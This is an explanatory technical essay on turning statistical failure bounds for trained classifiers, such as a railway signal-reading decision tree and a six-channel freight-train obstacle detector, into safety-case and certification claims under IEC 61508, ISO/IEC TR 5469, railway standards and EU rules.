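The tool cannot yet detect when a random split has put frames of the same signal into both the training and the test data, which is a serious fault for video. Developers have to prevent this themselves by splitting the data by signal. To catch differences in data preparation, they can feed raw camera data through the complete installed software and check that its outputs match those of the tested version.

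## Turning a numerical bound into a certification claim

A certifier who receives a bound on the failure probability also needs reasons to believe it. Developers set out those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim follows from smaller claims, and the smallest rest directly on evidence such as test records.

### A safety case for the red and green tree

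Suppose the three-leaf tree, with its threshold at 0.45, warns a train driver approaching a red signal. The driver still watches the signals, and the hazard analysis allows a failure probability of 0.001 per signal. At 20 signals an hour, that is one missed warning in 50 hours. If the tree controlled the brakes on its own, the same rate would be 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit. Kläs and colleagues argue that a warning that often fails can still be better than none, so its target can be much less strict than those in IEC 61508.

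The top claim is that on a named line, with a named camera, the probability that the next signal is red and the tree labels it green is at most 0.001, with 95 percent confidence. Kläs and colleagues would support it with a numerical argument and a separate one that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Careful training removes faults but doesn't reveal how often the remaining ones cause failures, so it counts only towards the argument about practicability. The numerical argument for the tree could look like this:

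| Claim | Evidence | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The test data represent operation | Signals drawn at random from a year of service, which the developers never saw | Nothing, if true |
| The labels are correct | 45,000 labels compared with the signalling records, none wrong | 0.0001 |
| The model is the frozen three-leaf tree | A check of all three boxes, only one of them green | Nothing, if true |
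| The tree rarely fails | 6,000 fresh signals without a dangerous failure | 0.00062 |
| The camera stays within its operating limits, or an alarm sounds | 45,000 recorded signals without an exception | 0.0001 |
| The installed software runs the tested tree | Conventional software checks, and identical answers to all test readings | Nothing, if true |
| Conditions stay the same | Weekly comparison with the signalling records | Nothing, if true |

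The total is 0.00082, which leaves a small margin. To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, the developer allows the test bound a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong and the bounds on labels and operating limits a 1.25 percent chance each.

The weekly comparison needs a rule for when to withdraw the tree. If the fleet passes 10,000 signals a week and the failure probability is 0.001, the tree will miss ten warnings a week on average, and 16 or more in fewer than one week in 20. The railway could therefore switch the function off if missed warnings reach 16 in a week.

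The argument about practicability covers what the developer could still improve. Moving the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 would turn another 3.5 percent of evenly spread readings red. That might prevent some missed warnings, but drivers may start to ignore a device that often warns them needlessly. The developer has to record this choice, along with any better camera or larger tree considered, and explain why the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. According to *Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, researchers are now submitting this pair of arguments to several standards projects.

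### How doubt limits the claim

Four rows of the table add nothing to the bound as long as their claims are true, but an assessor can rarely be certain of that. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the test data represent operation. If they don't, the test is worthless, but the tree still cannot fail dangerously more often than red signals occur, which is one time in ten. Even if the assessor treats the bound of 0.00082 as certain whenever the assumption holds, the probability of failure on the next signal can be as high as

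0.99 × 0.00082 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0018

This is almost twice the target. More testing of the same kind would not help, because the 1 percent doubt alone accounts for the whole target of 0.001. To meet the target with the existing test, the assessor would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of the assumption. A stricter target requires even more certainty, so evidence about how the data were collected can help more than another 10,000 test signals.

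Kläs and colleagues subtract measurable sources of doubt, such as wrong labels, from the target. Safeguards in operation can offset some of this reduction. In their stop-sign example, a monitor that catches 30 percent of failures and a check of the car's location together raise the maximum allowed miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.0025. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the maximum falls back to 0.0015.

### What the general standards accept

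One entry in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 seems to discourage trained components, though it does not ban them. A table in the part on software lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended has to justify it to the assessor.

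Braband and Schäbe read the entry narrowly. The standard's explanation of the term is about using AI to predict and correct faults, and the next entry in the table is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. They think such uses would make a control system unpredictable. A classifier that reads signals does not react to faults in the control system, so in their view the entry does not apply to it. The wording supports this reading, but the classifier still has to meet software requirements written for programs that people code from a specification. The draft of the third edition also still treats the probability of systematic failures as generally unquantifiable.

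ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to statistics. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I, which developers can build and review under existing safety standards;
- Class II, which needs additional methods;
- Class III, for which no sufficient methods are known.

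The program code of the red and green tree would fall into Class I, while the rule it learned from data probably belongs in Class II. For functions that nobody can prove correct, the report describes deriving an acceptable failure rate from the system's goals, then the test size from that rate and a confidence level. The 3/n rule takes this approach. According to the report, the result holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data in operation.

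The typical assessment in TR 5469 has two steps. The assessor analyses the model and treats the AI system as a normal mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. Braband and Schäbe proposed the same steps in nearly the same words in 2020, but they included a third, which TR 5469 leaves out. It was to give the AI system part of the budget for random failures. TR 5469 therefore supports calculating a failure probability but does not settle whether that probability may count against a SIL. It is also a technical report, so it contains only guidance.

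Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is to provide the binding text. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The published scope covers methods, risk factors and architectures but does not mention failure probabilities. The comment period for a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still describe the series as under development.

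### Railways, aviation and machinery

Railway standards offer less support. EN 50129, from 2018, covers safety cases for signalling electronics. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, found that only EN 50716 among the existing standards addresses the challenges of AI, and that it does so only abstractly, in an annex. These standards alone are not enough for a developer to get a statistical failure probability accepted for a trained component.

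*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) suggests certifying the conventional parts of a driverless train under the railway standards and only the obstacle detector under UL 4600, which allows for the remaining faults of machine learning. UL 4600 sets no numerical targets, so these must come from the railway's hazard analysis.

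The European aviation regulator, EASA, published a concept paper in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. One objective in the paper is for applicants to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which focuses on the development process. A failure probability would be part of the separate safety assessment of the aircraft system, as in Pai's braking example.

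The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, explain how it interacts with the EU's AI Act. The regulation singles out safety components that keep learning in use, so a tree that is fixed after training falls outside that category. But if no harmonised standard exists for the product, the manufacturer may still need an outside body to assess it, and the tree would then count as high-risk under the AI Act. Neither law sets a failure rate, and both leave such details to standards.

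### Six channels for a freight train

When a single classifier cannot meet a strict target, engineers can combine several so that the system fails only if all of them do. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculate the failure rate of such a system for driverless freight trains at speeds up to 120 km/h. The target is 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. They consider SIL 3 strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

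The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

The study concludes from published results that every current channel misses at least 2 percent of obstacles, and it uses 4 percent for its main example. It also assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day.

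| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A single channel misses the target by a factor of 33,000, while the full system is almost 300 times better than required. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not follow from its own inputs.

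This safety reduces availability, because a false alarm in any of the six channels stops the train. If each channel raised one every 100 hours, the train would brake needlessly about every 17 hours.

### Are the channels independent?

The final figure is 0.04⁶, so it holds only if the six channels fail independently. The table uses the beta-binomial model used for random forests to show how the figure changes with the correlation between the channels' misses, while each channel's miss rate stays at 4 percent.

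| Correlation | Missed obstacles per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| 0.03 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 375 |

In the five forests discussed earlier, the lowest correlation between trees was 0.12. Channels that use different methods should be less correlated than trees grown from the same data, but their correlation has to stay below about 0.035.

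Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska propose a statistical test of independence. For each image, a program marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of marks are related. This is the wrong thing to test, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their marks would be related even if their misses were not. Two channels could also rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at dusk. The test compares only the two channels within a module. Gleirscher et al. assume that the three modules are independent because they have different training and software.

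Counting shared misses would be more direct. In 10,000 obstacles, two independent channels would both miss about 16, but with a correlation of 0.05 they would both miss about 35, so a test of this size would probably reveal the correlation. It would not reveal a rare type of obstacle that all the channels miss. The whole target is used up if only one in 1,300 of a module's misses is common to all three modules, or one obstacle in about 830,000. Ruling out that rate by the 3/n rule takes 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss, as many as a direct test of the complete system would need. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each meeting two obstacles a day, would take more than three years to meet that many.

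The study has another method for finding unknown types of obstacle. It groups images that the network treats alike and draws random test images until every known group has appeared and no new one has. But this method can miss a type that makes up one obstacle in 830,000 as easily as any other random test can, so it needs just as many images.

The case for independence therefore has to rest mainly on design. TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant components differ, such as separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. A radar and a camera are less likely to miss the same dark object than two cameras. However, as the freight-train study acknowledges, EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so the calculation would have to rely on UL 4600 or a future railway standard.

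### A simple checker with a veto

A conventional program can also check the classifier's answers and block unsafe ones. TR 5469 describes such a program, called a supervisor, which keeps an AI system within limits that engineers have set and verified by ordinary methods.

The system then fails dangerously only if the classifier gives an unsafe answer and the checker lets it through. The system's failure probability therefore cannot exceed the checker's, even if the classifier is always wrong and the two are completely dependent. If the checker meets SIL 3, so does the combination. Unlike the argument for the six-channel design, this one requires no independence and no claim about the trained component.

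Relying on a checker works only if it can recognise every unsafe answer. But a checker that could always tell red from green would make the decision tree unnecessary. The report likewise warns that simple limits can restrict a trained component so much that it ends up imitating the limiter.

A checker is most useful when it solves an easier problem than the classifier or has information that the classifier lacks. Suppose the signalling centre transmits by radio which signals are red, but the radio works at only 90 percent of signals. Where it works, a checker can block every wrong "green". The tree's failures then matter only at the other 10 percent, and if the tree fails as often there as elsewhere, the failure probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If radio gaps are common in tunnels, and the tree fails more often in tunnels, the improvement is smaller. Kläs and colleagues caution that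 such architectures can often make a trained component less critical but can hardly ever remove it completely from the safety-critical path.

### Whether trained components should have numerical targets

Not everyone accepts failure probabilities for trained components. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods such as fault trees suit only random hardware failures, and that measuring software safety this way is technically infeasible and does not help find the design faults that cause harm. Khlaaf considers such methods even less suitable for machine learning, and recommends assessing the whole system within a precisely described set of operating conditions.

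The infeasibility objection is too broad. Khlaaf is mainly concerned with general-purpose models, which have no defined use, and a failure probability is meaningless without an operational profile. A decision tree that is fixed after training and reads signals on one railway line does have such a profile, and the railway can count the tree's failures. Khlaaf also gives a hazard a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ in an example risk assessment, so the disagreement is more about assigning probabilities to components than about using them at all.

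Khlaaf is right that a failure rate does not explain a failure, which is one reason to require the argument about practicability as well.

A worse problem with arguing from process alone is that the same training algorithm, careful staff and complete documentation could produce a tree with its threshold at 0.40 or at 0.45. One of these trees mislabels 3.5 percent of evenly spread inputs and the other mislabels none, and we can distinguish them only by using data.

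It is also hard to judge how much evidence a qualitative safety case needs. Wolny and colleagues describe a criticism of AMLAS, a popular method for building safety cases for machine learning. The method breaks a claim of "sufficient" safety down into claims of "sufficient" data quality and a "sufficiently" correct model. How good the data must be depends on how good the model is, so nobody can judge these claims separately. A numerical target for the overall safety claim would at least fix the total risk to be divided among the smaller claims. Wolny and colleagues also acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports the value of safety cases in general.

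Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems. That is still true for complex perception systems, but methods already exist for a small classifier with a stable profile and a moderate target. The remaining question for such a classifier is whether the standards will recognise these methods.

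### What safe.trAIn assessed

The German research project safe.trAIn wrote an example safety case for a realistic system, an AI-based obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, and had it assessed. The safety case covered only certain functions and aspects specific to AI. Zeller and Schnitzer, both of Siemens, describe the outcome but report no approval to run a driverless train with the detector.

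The argument relies on a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels, overfitting and lack of robustness, rather than on an overall failure probability. For each problem, the team defined requirements specific to the train, where possible with a numerical threshold, and assigned the evidence to a stage of development. Experts had to judge many of the thresholds, because it is often unclear how a single problem affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer also warn that such lists may be incomplete.

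They consider 17 of the problems manageable with existing methods, testing or documentation. The project could not demonstrate a solution for four others:

- differences between synthetic and real images;
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations;
- uncertainty in the model's answers;
- changes in the data during operation.

Methods exist for dealing with changes in the data, but the project had not applied them to the train. Three of the four gaps would also undermine a numerical bound. Synthetic test images may not represent operating conditions, a test can miss rare situations, and a change in the data can invalidate an old result. The project would therefore still have faced these problems with a numerical target, but the target would have shown how large each could be before the detector became too dangerous.

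Zeller and Schnitzer treat the last problem, concept drift, as irrelevant. Concept drift means that the correct answer for a given input changes over time. They reason that the obstacles will not change significantly, since humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for the shape of a person, but a regional train may run for 30 years, and in that time people will leave new kinds of vehicles and objects on the tracks. The safety case would need a deadline for rechecking this assumption.
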